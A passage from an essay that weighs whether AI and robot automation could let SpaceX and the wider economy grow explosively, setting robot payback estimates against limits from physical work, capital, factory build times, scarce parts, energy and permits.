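SpaceX isn't bound by these rates, because a single company can grow faster than the economy around it by buying equipment from others, and because Starship will carry far more per flight than Falcon. Reaching a million tonnes a year by 2030 would take growth by a factor of about 3.4 a year. In the wartime cases that Denain and Rivière list, US fighter plane production grew more slowly than that, but US tank production grew faster, by a factor of about 4.5 a year.

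The highest estimates are based on how quickly robots could pay for themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that a robot replacing a $50,000-a-year manual worker could bring its employer at least $250,000 a year, mostly because it could work around the clock. A $100,000 robot would then earn enough to buy a second one in about five months. The paper concludes that the number of robots could double in months even if their earnings alone funded new ones, and that with outside investment it could grow as fast as factories could build them. It also notes that fruit flies and duckweed copy themselves much faster than any factory does. These examples show what is physically possible, but they are little guide to how soon engineers could achieve anything similar.

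*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy that reinvests in capital and where automation improves as companies collect data. In this model, output becomes infinite within a finite time. No real factory can do that, but the model is useful for showing how automation and investment can keep reinforcing each other. According to the paper, growth driven by capital typically requires labor and capital to substitute easily for each other. They don't in a single plant over a short period.

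### Objections from physical work, capital, materials, energy and permits

All these estimates depend on machines doing both office work and physical work, but physical work may take much longer to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) includes a numerical example in which growing computing power automates office work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92. In between, physical work still needs people and holds back growth. The 80-year gap follows from the numbers chosen for the example, so it isn't much of a forecast. Xiaomi's robots cut their failure rate on one task almost fivefold in four months, which is evidence against a gap that long. But office work may well be automated first in rocket making, where AI could speed up engineering years before robots can install plumbing.

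Machines may also never manage a few of the tasks. Binder argues that even if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 could do the one that remained. The plant formula gives the same limit for a labor share of 0.95. This argument works better for a whole economy than for a rocket plant. If the remaining task is certifying welds on a propellant tank, a former accountant would need a lot of training to do it.

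Capital is a bigger obstacle for most companies than it is for SpaceX. SpaceX raised its capital spending on rockets and launch sites from $2.0 billion in 2024 to $3.8 billion in 2025, and it held about $100 billion in cash and securities at the end of June 2026. It is choosing to invest mostly in data centers, which took $15.8 billion of the $18.4 billion it invested in the second quarter. A smaller manufacturer with uncertain orders can't choose so freely where to invest. MDA, for example, would be unwise to double its capacity while its known orders fill less than two-thirds of it.

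Factories also take time to build, however much money is spent. Denain and Rivière found that a new one takes at least six to nine months in China and usually two years or more in Western countries, though converting an existing car plant can take six to ten months. Even with a huge wartime budget, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. Robots could eventually speed up construction, but people would have to build most of the first new factories.

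Raw materials seem unlikely to limit production much. Binder notes that mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would do little to slow growth, and a million tonnes of satellites is small next to the car industry's output. Specialized parts are more likely to run short. In robots, the scarcest part is the precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Denain and Rivière calculate that if every reducer of the scarcest types went into humanoids, there would be enough for only about 500,000 robots a year. They think makers could expand supply 10 to 30 times by 2030 if demand jumped. For data centers in orbit, chips are probably the hardest part to get. SpaceX wants to launch 100 gigawatts of computing power a year, about 50 times the total it expects to have running on Earth at the end of 2026.

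Energy would slow a whole economy more than a single factory. Power stations need a lot of equipment relative to their output, so electricity is among the slower sectors in Binder's model. Oil would run short after the economy had grown severalfold. Binder estimates that doubling times would be closer to two years than one if countries also stopped burning coal and gas because of climate change. A rocket company could build its own power supply, as xAI did for its data centers, but it would need equipment that many other companies also wanted.

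Permits are harder to assess because they depend on what governments decide. SpaceX needs zoning and building approvals for its factories, air permits for its generators and separate licenses for its launches. Binder argues that regulation would delay an industrial explosion but not stop it, since a state or country that refused would see its neighbors get richer. That may be true of robots, which almost any country could build, but it is less convincing for rockets. US arms-export rules make it hard for an American company to move its engine plant abroad, and few places have both a suitable launch site and the skilled people to run it.

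*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine such counterarguments and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive. It concludes that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labor, but that high confidence isn't justified, partly because of open questions about regulation and physical bottlenecks. Rocket and satellite manufacturing faces both more directly than most industries do. Even if the whole economy could double every year, a launch company might still have to wait for a launch pad, a license or a shipment of chips.
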